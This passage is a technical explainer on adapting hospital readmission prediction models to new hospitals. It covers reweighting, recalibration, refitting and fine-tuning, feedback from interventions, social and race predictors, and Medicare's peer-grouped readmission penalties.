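The targeted update did at least as well as full retraining in every column. The first two differences are small enough to be due to chance. The third is large, but Singh and colleagues found that group by searching for people whom retraining had harmed, so almost any other model would have looked good in comparison. The group was also small, so the retrained model's AUC could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.25 to 0.59. The result shows that a small correction can be enough and that retraining may harm some people while it helps on average. Nobody has repeated the experiment with readmission.

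### Measuring how much each input contributes

SHIFT gives yes-or-no answers. Feng and colleagues, many of whom also worked on SHIFT, had earlier published a method that estimates how much each input contributes. It divides the change in error into three parts instead of two:

$$\Lambda = \Lambda_W + \Lambda_Z + \Lambda_Y.$$

In the readmission example, $\Lambda_W$ is the part due to different demographics, and $\Lambda_Z$ is the part due to different diagnoses among people with the same demographics. $\Lambda_Y$ is the part due to different risks among people with the same demographics and diagnoses.

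The method then divides the second and third parts among the diagnoses. For a set of diagnoses $s$, it measures how well a change in those alone accounts for the pattern of errors across demographic groups:

$$v(s) = 1 - \frac{E_1[(\Delta_s(W) - \Delta(W))^2]}{E_1[\Delta(W)^2]}.$$

Here $\Delta(W)$ is the change in error among people with demographics $W$ when all the diagnoses change, and $\Delta_s(W)$ is the change when only those in $s$ do. A value of 1 means the set explains the whole pattern. The method then gives each diagnosis a Shapley value, a measure from game theory of the average amount the diagnosis adds to $v$ when it joins every possible set of the others. With 16 diagnoses there are 65,536 sets, so the method samples them.

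Like SHIFT, this method requires outcomes from both groups of patients, whereas Ulichney and Coston's method needs outcomes only from the source. It also assumes that every kind of target patient exists at the source, and that the diagnoses in $s$ influence the others and not the reverse. It does not require knowing every causal relationship among the inputs.

Feng and colleagues examined the fall in accuracy described earlier, using 3,750 records from general patients and 3,750 from heart failure patients. The fall came mostly from covariate shift. Two of the 16 diagnoses contributed most to the part of the fall due to diagnoses: drug-induced or toxic conditions, and mental and substance use disorders in remission. Most of the others contributed little or nothing. This result was far more useful than the simple comparison of averages, which had flagged nearly everything. The hospital's clinicians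 found it plausible because substance use is a major cause of heart failure among their patients. There was too little data to say which of the two diagnoses mattered more.

The method does not divide the demographic part any further, which is a drawback for anyone studying locality bias. A hospital could learn that different demographics had raised the error by 3 points, but not whether age or race was responsible. Singh and colleagues add that methods of this kind need large datasets and give unreliable confidence intervals for inputs that contribute almost nothing.

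The two methods can also point to different causes. Both teams used the same census survey to study the move to Louisiana. Feng and colleagues ranked income first among the causes of the outcome shift. The SHIFT analysis identified demographics instead, and the group of employment inputs that included income was not among its suspected causes. The results may differ because the earlier method set age, sex and race aside before ranking the other inputs, so it could not rank them above income. An analyst who used only one method would have had a clear answer and no sign that it depended on the choice of method. The emergency visits are a more convincing case because the researchers went back to the database, found the discrepancy and saw the effect shrink when they fixed it.

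## Adjusting a model with the new hospital's data

Once the target hospital has ruled out errors in its data, it can try to adapt the model to its own patients. The simplest methods change the model very little and require little data from the target. Weighting requires only the model's inputs for the target's patients, recalibration also requires some of their outcomes, and refitting the whole model can require thousands of discharges.

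### Weighting the source's patients

Weighting works by making the source's patients resemble the target's. Write $\ell(x)$ for a model's average error on patients with record $x$. Its average error at the target is then

$$E_1[\ell] = \sum_x p_1(x)\,\ell(x) = \sum_x p_0(x)\,\frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)}\,\ell(x) = E_0[w(x)\,\ell(x)], \qquad w(x) = \frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)}.$$

The middle step only multiplies and divides by $p_0(x)$. An analyst can therefore minimise the error for the target's mix of patients without knowing any of the target's outcomes, by refitting the model on the source's records and weighting each patient by $w(x)$. The derivation uses the same $\ell(x)$ for both hospitals, so it assumes no outcome shift, as does *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026).

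Suppose 2,000 of the source hospital's 10,000 patients (20%) are over 80, compared with 60% of the target hospital's patients. Each source patient over 80 gets a weight of $0.6/0.2 = 3$, and everyone else gets $0.4/0.8 = 0.5$. The older patients now count as 6,000 and the younger ones as 4,000, which matches the target hospital's age mix.

The price is precision. A common measure of it is the effective sample size,

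$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{(2{,}000 \times 3 + 8{,}000 \times 0.5)^2}{2{,}000 \times 3^2 + 8{,}000 \times 0.5^2} = 5{,}000.$$

The weighted data are about as informative as 5,000 unweighted patients, because a fifth of the patients carry three fifths of the weight. If a second, unrelated input differed just as much between the hospitals, the figure would halve again to 2,500. With ten such inputs in total, it would be about 10. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) therefore recommends selecting a few features before weighting. A sensible start would be to drop inputs that differ between the hospitals but have little to do with readmission.

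The true weights are unknown, but the analyst can estimate them with the classifier that predicts which hospital a record came from. If the classifier was trained on equal numbers of records from each hospital and gives a record a 75% chance of being from the target, the weight is $0.75/0.25 = 3$. The estimates are least reliable where the weights are largest, because the source hospital rarely treated patients like these.

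A compromise is to raise each weight to a power between 0 (no correction) and 1 (full correction). With a power of 0.5, the weights in the example become 1.73 and 0.71. Patients over 80 then make up 38% of the weighted sample, short of 60%, but the effective sample size rises to about 8,300. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) reports that the best power depends on things the analyst doesn't know, such as how noisy the outcomes are and how badly the model fits. The paper proposes averaging several models instead of relying on one power.

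### Where weighting fails

If the source had no patients over 80, reweighting could not make up for their absence. Having very few is nearly as bad. If a single patient had to represent 20% of the target's population, that patient would get a weight of 2,000, and the model's predictions for the whole group would depend on whether that one person was readmitted.

Weighting also does not correct outcome shift. In the example of unrecorded financial hardship, identical records get identical weights, so the weighted model still predicts 13% where the true rate is 19%.

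Butler and colleagues describe a hypothetical sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. Researchers see that the inputs differ and try weighting, which hardly helps because the hospitals use different monitors, which give different readings for the same patient. They needed to calibrate the measurements instead. The emergency visits that two hospitals had extracted differently required the same kind of correction.

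### Moving every prediction by the same amount

Recalibration uses the target's outcomes, and it can correct the average effect of an outcome shift even if nobody knows the cause. Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues (2017), in *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method*, set out the usual versions. Let $Z_0 = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ be the log odds of a patient's predicted risk $p$. The simplest correction changes only the intercept:

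$$Z_1 = a + Z_0.$$

To move an average risk of 13% to 19%, $a$ has to be about

$$\ln\frac{0.19}{0.81} - \ln\frac{0.13}{0.87} = -1.45 + 1.90 = 0.45,$$

or slightly more if the predictions vary widely. This multiplies everyone's odds by 1.57. A predicted risk of 5% becomes 8%, 20% becomes 28%, and 40% becomes 51%.

The hospital needs fairly few patients because it estimates only one number. With 500 discharges and a true rate of 19%, the measured rate would usually fall between 16% and 22%. Correcting the model to any rate in that range would bring its average prediction closer to the true rate than the original 13%.

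The second version also changes the slope:

$$Z_2 = a + b\,Z_0.$$

A value of $b$ below 1 makes overly extreme predictions less extreme. With $b = 0.8$ and $a = -0.38$, a predicted risk of 13% stays the same, while 5% rises to 6% and 40% falls to 33%. Estimating the slope $b$ takes more data than estimating the intercept $a$, as it does in validation.

*Beyond discrimination* (2017) compared recalibration methods for predicting readmission, using 120,000 admissions to an academic hospital in Manhattan. Logistic calibration and Platt scaling, which both fit a slope and an intercept, did better than an adjustment based on the overall readmission rate. According to the paper, miscalibrated models may raise the cost of intervening, and preventing readmissions is worth an estimated maximum of $1,720 per patient if a readmission costs $11,862.

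The correction also depends on which discharges the hospital counts. Zhao, Tanner and colleagues (2020), in *Common sampling and modeling approaches to analyzing readmission risk that ignore clustering*, studied 17,284 patients with diabetes at Boston Medical Center. The readmission rate was 20.3% among all their discharges but 10.2% among each patient's first. A hospital that recalibrated its model on first discharges alone but used it for every discharge would underestimate the average readmission risk by about half.

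### One correction for two kinds of patient

If $b$ is positive, neither formula changes the order of the patients, so the AUC stays the same. A hospital with 100 follow-up places would offer them to the same 100 people before and after the adjustment.

Recalibration also leaves predictions wrong for a hidden subgroup. In the hardship example, the recalibrated model predicts a 19% risk for everyone, which is still 6 points too low for people in hardship and now 9 points too high for everyone else.

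Sometimes a hospital applies one correction to every patient even though its records identify the subgroup. In *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, Dam, de Bruin and colleagues (2025) moved models between three Dutch hospitals. The models predicted whether a patient leaving intensive care would return to it or die within seven days. The table below shows one model's predictions at Amsterdam University Medical Center after it was trained on data from the other two hospitals. The middle column is a rough calculation of what a single change of intercept would do.

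| Amsterdam patients | Average prediction | After one intercept change | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiac surgery | 6.8% | 4.9% | 2.2% |
| All others | 9.3% | 6.8% | 9.2% |
| Everyone | 8.1% | 5.9% | 5.9% |

The model was already right for patients who had not had heart surgery. A single correction would fix the overall average, but it would make these patients' predictions much too low and still leave the surgical patients' predictions at more than twice the observed rate. A separate intercept for heart surgery would avoid this, similar to the targeted update that Singh and colleagues made with SHIFT.

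Lack of data does not fully explain the error. One of the two source hospitals performed no heart surgery, but the other treated many heart surgery patients. A model trained only on the second hospital's data overestimated the Amsterdam patients' risk even more, putting it at 8.5%. That hospital's own surgical patients had an outcome rate of 4.3%, about twice Amsterdam's.

### Refitting on too few patients

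If an input has a different effect at the target, as albumin did in Dresden and Boston, no change to the intercept or overall slope will put it right. The hospital has to re-estimate the coefficients themselves:

$$Z_3 = a + \sum_i b_i x_i.$$

Coefficients refitted on few patients will partly reflect chance. *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* reports that refitting a score on 250 people from each new survey lowered the median AUC by about 0.04 compared with leaving the score alone. Those samples typically contained only 19 to 27 suicide attempts. A readmission model would have a similar problem, since 250 discharges at a 12% readmission rate include only 30 readmissions.

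Elayan, Broomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)*, compared most of these methods on one problem, predicting death within five years of diagnosis in different parts of England. The smallest target was the North East, with 235 patients. There, a model from the other regions needed no correction, and the alternatives that relied more heavily on local data did worse:

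| North East, 235 patients | AUC | Calibration slope (1 is ideal) |
|---|---|---|
| Model from other regions, unchanged | 0.786 | 1.01 |
| Model from weighted outside patients plus local ones | 0.753 | 0.77 |
| New model from local patients only | 0.727 | 0.29 |

A slope of 0.29 means that the predictions are far too extreme. If they were accurate for patients near the average risk of 25%, a patient with a predicted risk of 5% would have an actual risk of about 16%. Intercept recalibration did no harm in the North East. In London, which had 1,492 patients, the unchanged model overestimated deaths by 5.8 percentage points, and every method largely removed the error. The unchanged model's AUC there was 0.80, which did not reveal the error.

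The number of patients needed depends on the number of coefficients. Zhao and colleagues, who started with 46 candidate inputs, found that the measured performance of their readmission models was unstable in samples of fewer than 6,000 to 8,000 patients. Dam and colleagues calculated that a model with 52 inputs needed between 7,300 and 8,800. The Dresden threshold of 500 local patients marks a different point, where a logistic regression trained only on local data overtakes one that also uses outside data, and both could still be poor.

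The successful refitting in Maryland and Florida drew on half of each state's medicine discharges, and few single hospitals have anything comparable.

Refitting also changes which patients staff hear about. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) uses a measure of this called rank-based compatibility:

$$C^R = P(\text{new model orders a pair correctly} \mid \text{old model did}),$$

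where each pair consists of one patient who had the outcome and one who did not. Recalibration with a positive slope always scores 1. A refitted model usually scores less, even if its AUC is higher. The paper examined an update for emergency departments that added data available for only some patients. The update improved prediction but pushed patients without the new data down the alert lists. A readmission model that gained, say, results from a hospital's own clinics might do the same to people who get their routine care elsewhere.

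### Letting the data choose the method

Vergouwe and colleagues propose a series of tests for deciding how much to change. Each compares how well two versions of the model fit the target's outcomes, with an allowance for the number of coefficients:

1. The analyst compares a fully refitted model with the original. If the refitted one is not significantly better, the original stays.
2. Otherwise, the analyst compares the refitted model with one that has only a new intercept. If refitting is not significantly better, the hospital adopts the new intercept.
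3. Otherwise, the analyst compares the refitted model with one that has a new intercept and slope, and adopts refitting only if it is significantly better than that too.

They tried this on a model that identifies harmless prostate cancers. Of the patients used to build it, 20% had such a cancer, compared with 49% of 278 men in a Dutch screening programme. The refitted model was significantly better than the original ($p < 0.001$), so an analyst who made only that comparison would have chosen to refit. But it was not significantly better than the original with only a new intercept ($p = 0.40$). The refitted model was also overconfident, with a calibration slope of 0.86 after correction for overfitting, or 0.76 when only the first 100 men were used.

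The procedure helps prevent refitting on weak evidence, but in a large sample it can select refitting even when the gain is very small. In a sample of 2,019 feverish children, it selected a full refit that raised the AUC from 0.76 to 0.77.

*Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that neither this procedure nor routine refitting ever outperformed recalibration, and that both often needed much more data to match it. All the strategies worked better than leaving the model unchanged. The study updated a model repeatedly over time, which may involve smaller changes than moving it to another hospital. According to *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, recalibration is likely to fall short when the inputs' effects differ between the two groups and the calibration plot is inconsistent across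 the range of risks.

Recalibration is the better default for a readmission model, because models moved to a new hospital more often got the average risk wrong than ranked patients poorly. A hospital can also update a model when its performance declines rather than on a fixed schedule. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* describes a project that monitored a kidney injury model for six years and changed it only when its performance declined. With one retraining and two recalibrations, the model was better calibrated than the comparison models, including one that was retrained every year.

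### Fine-tuning a larger model

Fine-tuning falls between recalibrating a model and building a new one. It can change all of the model's parameters, but it usually changes them only a little. In New York, fine-tuning improved calibration more than AUC.

Burkhart, Ramadan and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models for electronic health records*, tested adjustment with local data across a much wider demographic gap. They trained a model on hospital records from Boston, where about 15% of the patients were Black, and moved it to the University of Chicago, where 65% of the test patients were Black. Classifiers built on the model predicted death in hospital, long stays, intensive care and mechanical ventilation. They could lose a lot of accuracy in Chicago, but fine-tuning on 5% of the local patients, with another 5% used to monitor progress, helped limit the loss.

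The paper's figures suggest that the length of the records, rather than race, explains that loss. An anomaly detector trained on Boston records flagged 9% of the Boston test stays and 48% of the Chicago ones. In Chicago, 64% of the flagged patients and 66% of the others were Black, so race did not distinguish the two groups. But the hospitals' records differed in length, with an average first day in hospital producing about four times as much data in Chicago as in Boston. Fine-tuning may have taught the model more about how the other hospital keeps records than about its patients' illnesses.

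Starting from another hospital's model helps less as local data accumulate. *Multi-lingual Multi-institutional Electronic Health Record based Predictive Model* (2026) moved models between hospital datasets and fine-tuned them on either 10% or all of the target's training data. Models fine-tuned on all of it performed about as well as models trained only on the target's data. Reusing a model therefore worked well, but it gave a hospital with plenty of records little extra accuracy.

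*Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes research on Boston data in which repeatedly updating a model could raise its false positive rate while its AUC looked stable. Retraining on the full history was more robust than updating only on recent patients.

### Retraining for veterans

A large local dataset can greatly improve a model and still leave it working better for some patients than for others. In *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility*, Naderalvojoud, Curtin and colleagues (2025) studied a model trained on Stanford's records to predict prolonged opioid use, meaning a new prescription between 90 and 180 days after surgery. They applied it to 397,150 patients of the Veterans Health Administration, 34.3% of whom had prolonged use, compared with 14.7% of the Stanford patients.

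The model's AUC fell from 0.74 at Stanford to 0.70 among veterans. After the researchers retrained it on 80% of the veterans' records, it reached 0.82 on the rest. It still performed unevenly across groups, including those defined by earlier opioid use and by severity of other illness. Before retraining, the AUC had been 0.63 for veterans who had taken opioids in the year before surgery and 0.68 for those who had not. Naderalvojoud and colleagues conclude that better overall performance does not ensure equal benefit, and they suggest training separate models for veterans with and without earlier opioid use.

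The conclusion is reasonable, but some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. Both groups' AUCs were below the overall 0.70 because earlier opioid use is a strong predictor, but it cannot help rank patients with the same history of use. A lower AUC in one group may also mean only that its patients have similar risks.

The paper also reports that the model was useful for patients with earlier opioid use only at a risk threshold of about 50%, up from about 20% at Stanford. It bases this on net benefit. If a share $p$ of patients has the outcome and doctors treat everyone, the net benefit at threshold $t$ is

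$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is zero when $t = p$. The threshold therefore rose because about half of these veterans went on to prolonged use, and it would have risen for a perfect model too. Calibration is better evidence of a problem. For patients with earlier opioid use, the Stanford model underestimated the risk wherever it predicted less than 60%, so a hospital that relied on it would have overlooked people who needed attention.

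### Outcomes the hospital has already changed

Once staff act on a model's predictions, each update uses outcomes that partly reflect the help patients received, a problem that a silent run avoids. Suppose a nurse's calls reduce the readmission rate for a group of patients from 30% to 20%. A model retrained on these records will predict a 20% risk for similar patients. If the hospital calls only patients whose predicted risk is above 25%, it will stop calling them, and their readmission rate will return to 30%.

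A difference in how many patients the nurses reach can also look like a difference in risk. If they reach 90% of one group and 50% of another, the groups' readmission rates will be 21% and 25%, even though their risks without a call are the same.

HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* (2023) reports a simulation by Akhil Vaid and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York, based on 130,000 critical care admissions. After retraining, a model that predicted deaths lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly did not flag. The researchers found no updating method that always preserved performance.

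Recording who received a call helps because the model can then use the call as an input, but the data must also include similar patients who did not get one. A hospital adopting its first model can use outcomes from before the launch, but these too reflect whatever follow-up it offered at the time, as with the Taiwanese hospital's existing rule for high-risk patients.

Liu, Schechtman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Capacity Awareness to Minimize Hospital Readmissions*, point out that a hospital sees whether a patient returns only for the length of stay it chose. If it always sends one group home on day three, its records contain no evidence of whether staying until day five would have helped. A model retrained on these records may keep underestimating the benefit of a longer stay, and the hospital may keep sending that group home early.

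As a remedy, Liu and colleagues propose using the variation in discharge dates that crowding already creates, because they consider it unethical to vary the dates at random. Each day, the hospital sets a target for how many patients should remain, then discharges those who would gain least from staying longer until it reaches the target. Patients go home sooner on busy days than on quiet ones, so over time the records cover every length of stay for every type of patient. Liu and colleagues prove that repeated retraining then converges on the true risks, even if the initial model is biased, as long as arrivals are random and the model can represent those risks.

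In simulations based on a partner hospital's patient data, this policy reduced the error in the learned risks by 24% to 25% compared with existing approaches, such as discharging patients below a fixed risk. It also reduced the gap in readmission costs between demographic groups, adjusted for their baseline risks, by 38% to 63%.

In the simulated hospital, only crowding and a patient's recorded type determine the discharge date. Real doctors also keep patients longer because they look unwell, and may not record why. Patients who stayed longer would then be sicker than their records show, and a retrained model could underestimate how much longer stays help.

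## Adding race, income and neighbourhood to the predictors

After collecting outcomes, a hospital that adopts a model can recalibrate or refit it. The hospital could instead add information the model lacked, such as the financial hardship that went unrecorded in the earlier example. Researchers have often added social variables to readmission models but have rarely tested the resulting models at another hospital.

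### Facts about a patient and averages for an area

Some social variables, such as housing, transport and insurance, describe the individual patient. Hospitals usually know a patient's insurance but record most of the others poorly. Belouali and colleagues searched their Maryland patients' diagnosis codes for social problems and found a code for homelessness in only 391 records, or 0.1%. Another 786 patients had a code for trouble getting food, and 37% of them were readmitted, compared with 11% of all patients. Part of that gap may exist because each readmission gives staff another chance to enter the code.

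Other variables describe where the patient lives and can be looked up from an address. The Area Deprivation Index, for example, combines 17 measures of income, employment, education, housing and household make-up. It gives a score to each census block group, an area of 600 to 3,000 people, according to *Area-based Deprivation Indices and Healthcare-Associated Infections*. Census tracts are larger, and a county can have hundreds of thousands of residents.

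An area average gives everyone in the area the same value. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that patients in hardship have a 25% risk of readmission and others have a 10% risk. A hospital draws equal numbers of patients from two areas, and hardship affects 40% of patients from the poorer area and 10% from the richer one. A model that uses only the area predicts a 16% risk for everyone from the poorer area and 11.5% for everyone from the richer one. Its prediction is 13.5 percentage points too low for a patient in hardship from the richer area. Its AUC is 0.55, compared with 0.62 for a model that uses each patient's hardship status.

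An area's average can also mislead when the model is used at another hospital. A safety-net hospital may draw mainly the poorest residents of the same poorer area. Its readmission rate for patients from that area will be 22% if 80% of them are in hardship, but the model will still predict 16%.

Even a real link between neighbourhood and readmission may add little to a prediction. In *Neighborhood disadvantage and 30-day readmission risk following Clostridioides difficile infection hospitalization*, a study of patients with a serious bowel infection, the predicted risk after adjustment for other factors was 24.1% for those from the most disadvantaged neighbourhoods and 21.6% for the rest. If 15% of patients came from such neighbourhoods, a model using only this distinction would have an AUC of about 0.51. For several other digestive conditions, *Neighborhood Socioeconomic Deprivation and 30-Day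 Outcomes After Admission for Common Gastrointestinal Conditions* found that the link disappeared after adjustment for differences in patients, their access to care and hospitals.

### Social variables added to LACE

Belouali and colleagues tested both types of variable on Maryland's 2019 inpatients. They fitted logistic regressions on a random half of the patients and tested them on the other half. The basic model used LACE's four components. The larger models added the social diagnosis codes and marital status, a selection of county statistics, or all of these.

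| Patients | AUC, LACE components | AUC, all social variables added | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.698 | 0.708 | 1.0 |
| Black | 0.683 | 0.699 | 1.6 |
| White | 0.696 | 0.705 | 0.9 |
| Other races | 0.759 | 0.762 | 0.3 (could be chance) |
| Aged 65 or older | 0.646 | 0.660 | 1.4 |
| Aged 18 to 44 | 0.768 | 0.774 | 0.6 |
| Men | 0.670 | 0.684 | 1.4 |
| Women | 0.717 | 0.724 | 0.7 |

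Adding only the patient-level variables raised the overall AUC to 0.702, and adding only the county statistics raised it to 0.705. The gains were largest in some of the groups for which LACE had worked worst, but they closed little of the gap between groups. Belouali and colleagues estimate that the overall gain would classify another 3,166 patients correctly and might save $5.4 million a year. That estimate misreads the AUC, which is the share of pairs of patients ranked in the right order rather than the share of patients classified correctly. Among the 979 pairs in the earlier group of 100 Maryland patients, a gain of 0.01 means about ten more pairs in the right order.

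The paper also reports that the patient-level variables improved the Brier score from 0.22 to 0.09. But predicting the average risk of 11.2% for every patient would have scored 0.10, so the basic model's percentages must have been badly wrong. The likely cause is a setting that gave returning patients extra weight during fitting. The tuning procedure could switch this setting on or off for each model. If so, social information contributed little to the improvement.

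The random split is the main reason to doubt that the county statistics would help elsewhere. Maryland has only 24 counties, if the city of Baltimore is counted as one, and patients from the same counties were in both halves. A few statistics are enough to tell the counties apart, so the model could learn each county's readmission rate without capturing what made it high or low.

The model predicted a lower risk for patients whose county had more uninsured adults and a higher risk for those whose county had more mental health practitioners. Lack of insurance is unlikely to reduce the need for readmission, though it may keep people from returning to hospital. The study also missed returns to hospitals outside Maryland, which would make readmission risk in counties near Washington, DC, look lower than it is. In another state, the same county statistics could shift predictions in the wrong direction.

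### Four more tests in one hospital each

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the impact of social determinants of health on predictive models*, used 19,941 admissions to a New York hospital. They added race, language, marital status, insurance and census-tract data to a simplified HOSPITAL score. The AUC for all patients rose from 0.66 to 0.67, a difference that chance could explain. The AUC rose from 0.70 to 0.73 for Medicaid patients and for obese patients, and from 0.66 to 0.68 for those aged 65 or older. These three gains were statistically significant, but the team did not correct for the many comparisons it made.

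In Chicago, adding tract-level data on social conditions did not improve predictions. Obuobi, Chua and colleagues (2021), in *Social determinants of health and hospital readmissions*, studied 37,105 admissions, 63% of which were for patients from neighbourhoods in extreme poverty. The HOSPITAL score had an AUC of 0.735 alone and 0.713 with the tract data. They conclude that the score already reflects social conditions, because poorer patients are sicker. But they also found that social conditions explained only 0.2% of the variation in the score, so it can't reflect much of what the tract data measure. The large share of very poor patients does not seem to explain the result either, because the tract data also did not help (an AUC of 0.721) in a sample with a more even mix of neighbourhoods. Tract averages may describe individual patients too poorly, and the team acknowledges that patient-level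 data might lead to a different conclusion.

The most recent results also conflict. *Predictive Analysis of Social Determinants of Health in Posterior Cervical Spine Surgery* reports that a tract-level vulnerability index did not improve prediction of 90-day readmission. *Leveraging a machine learning model to predict hospital readmission risk* (Zhang, 2026) reports that performance rose from 0.68 with clinical data alone to 0.79 with social data added. But the paper also gives 0.68 as the figure for logistic regression and 0.79 as the figure for boosted trees, so the change of algorithm could account for the whole gain.

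### From Nashville to New Hampshire

Better predictions at the hospital where a model was built don't show that it will work elsewhere. Brown, Ricket and colleagues ran the most direct test of this in *Information Extraction From Electronic Health Records to Predict Readmission* (2022). They trained models on 6,165 heart attack patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville and applied them to 4,024 at Dartmouth-Hitchcock in New Hampshire. A program searched the clinical notes for seven risk factors, including living alone, having practical help and taking medicines as prescribed.

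| | Vanderbilt | Dartmouth |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission rate | 15.1% | 10.2% |
| Notes mention taking medicines as prescribed, or not | 5% | 60% |
| Notes mention practical help | 35% | 85% |
| Notes mention depression | 12% | 37% |
| AUC, clinical data only | 0.67 to 0.71 | 0.53 to 0.66 |
| AUC, with social factors | 0.65 to 0.70 | 0.52 to 0.63 |

The AUC ranges cover ten versions of the model. Adding the social factors raised the AUC in eight versions at Vanderbilt, though never significantly, and lowered it in seven at Dartmouth. The study could reliably detect only gains of about 4 points or more, so it could have missed a gain as small as Maryland's.

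Dartmouth's staff must record noteworthy details about patients' medicines more often, or in words that the program recognises, because patients in New Hampshire are surely not twelve times as likely to have something worth recording. A variable meant to help the model work at other hospitals therefore introduced a new difference between them. The clinical models also did badly at Dartmouth, partly because some of Vanderbilt's variables were unavailable there, so the test is weaker evidence about the effect of the social conditions themselves.

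The program also read notes written up to 30 days after discharge, which no hospital would have when the patient goes home. Some of these notes may come from the readmission itself. *Augmenting the Hospital Score with social risk factors to improve prediction* (Ricket, Matheny and colleagues, 2024) used the same Vanderbilt notes and raised the HOSPITAL score's AUC from 0.635 to 0.669. The later notes may have contributed to that gain. The gain was no longer significant when the model used the score's separate items instead of their total.

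*Effect of disability, homelessness, and neighborhood marginalization on risk adjustment* describes a broader test, in which each hospital in turn served as the test site for a model fitted on the others. Adding the social variables left the AUC for readmission within seven days at 0.64 and did not improve calibration.

Some social variables have no equivalent elsewhere. A Singapore model's predictors included a stay in a subsidised ward and help from Medifund, a government fund for patients who can't pay their bills. *Predicting 30-Day Readmissions in an Asian Population* acknowledges that such factors are often specific to one country. Zhang and colleagues point out that even within the United States, living near public transport may matter most in New York, while having a car may matter more elsewhere.

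### Should the model know a patient's race?

Race is easier to find in hospital records than hardship, and it is related to many of the same conditions. How much it would add to a readmission model depends on the other inputs. *Racial and Ethnic Differences in 30-Day Hospital Readmissions* reports that, among insured patients with diabetes, Black patients had 1.15 times the odds of readmission of white patients of the same age and sex. Accounting for illness reduced this to 1.10, details of the hospital stay to 1.07, and income to 1.06. If a white patient has a 15% risk, 1.06 times the odds means a risk of just under 16% for a comparable Black patient.

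Supporters of including race argue that leaving it out can harm the people the omission is meant to protect. If two groups with the same records have different risks, a model without race predicts a risk between the two, which is too low for the group at higher risk. *Methods for Using Race and Ethnicity in Prediction Models* gives the example of a lung cancer screening tool that selects people by the years of life they stand to gain. Removing race made the tool's underlying models miscalibrated and substantially reduced the number of African Americans eligible for screening. The estimates of benefit assume that the model with race is right for everyone, and the data on Asian Americans were too sparse to check this well.

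Opponents of using race as a predictor reply that it has no fixed biological meaning and that its coefficient may reflect unequal treatment. Formulas for kidney function used to include a correction that raised the estimates for Black patients. According to *Critical Appraisal for Racial and Ethnic Equity in Clinical Prediction Models Extension*, the correction could delay these patients' referrals to specialists and their transplants, and a national task force had it removed.

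In *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026) added race to a model that predicted which emergency patients would be admitted to the Boston hospital whose records make up MIMIC-IV. The AUC stayed at 0.84, but the share of admissions that the model correctly predicted fell from 54% to 43% among Black patients and from 49% to 39% among Hispanic patients. Licoppe and colleagues warn that such a model could underestimate these patients' need for a bed, and suggest using race to check a model for fairness instead of as an input.

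Their figures also support another reading, in which the model with race had learned that doctors admitted Black patients less often than white patients with similar records. Among Black patients, it caught about 740 fewer admissions but raised about 770 fewer false alarms, so its overall accuracy hardly changed. Its lower predictions may have been right because those patients were less ill in ways the records missed, or they may have reproduced doctors' decisions to turn away people who needed a bed. The data can't be used to tell which, because the outcome the model predicts is the doctors' own decision.

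The case for including race therefore depends largely on what the outcome measures. Death is a direct measure of harm, so a race term that improves predictions of death is easier to defend. Readmission depends on both illness and access to care. In the American studies, Black patients usually return more often, so a race term would tend to raise their scores and bring them more follow-up. For a group that stays away from hospital because of cost or mistrust, it would tend to lower scores and reduce follow-up.

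Opponents prefer to measure the causes directly. *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (2025) uses Californian census data to show that race and sex alone don't capture disadvantage, because local conditions also affect people's incomes. Supporters can answer that hospitals seldom have good data on those causes. The 391 homelessness codes in Maryland are an example.

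A race term also carries assumptions from the place where researchers estimated it. *The ARIC predictive model reliably predicted risk of type II diabetes* points out that an American model with two racial groups doesn't show how to classify patients in an Asian country with three or more. It recommends re-estimating the race terms from local data. Tests of a kidney disease model had mixed results. *The International IgA Nephropathy Network Prediction Tool Underestimates Disease Progression* found that the model underestimated how often the disease progressed in India, and that the version with race underestimated it more. In *Validation of the children international IgA nephropathy prediction tool*, the version with race ranked Chinese children better than the version without it (0.685 against 0.640), but the study had too few patients to rule out chance.

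### Poverty and Medicare's penalties

A similar argument has changed how Medicare penalises hospitals. CMS compares each hospital's readmissions with an expected rate, and its risk model originally adjusted for illness, age and sex but not poverty. Critics said this punished safety-net hospitals for circumstances outside their control. *Readmissions performance and penalty experience of safety-net hospitals* cites a reanalysis in which adding neighbourhood deprivation to the risk model made safety-net hospitals look better and other hospitals look worse. Opponents of adjusting for poverty feared that a higher expected rate for poor patients would excuse substandard care.

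Congress chose a compromise that took effect in fiscal year 2019. CMS leaves the risk model alone but sorts hospitals into five peer groups by the share of their Medicare stays in which the patient also had full Medicaid benefits. The penalty is

$$\min\left(3\%,\; \sum_c N\, s_c \max(R_c - m_c,\, 0)\right),$$

where $R_c$ is the hospital's excess readmission ratio for condition $c$, $m_c$ is the median ratio in its peer group, and $s_c$ is the condition's share of the hospital's Medicare payments. The factor $N$ keeps the programme's total savings about the same as before. Under the old rule, $m_c$ was 1 for every hospital. A safety-net hospital with a ratio of 1.03 now escapes a penalty for that condition if its group's median is 1.04. A hospital with few poor patients and a ratio of 0.99 can incur one if its group's median is 0.98.

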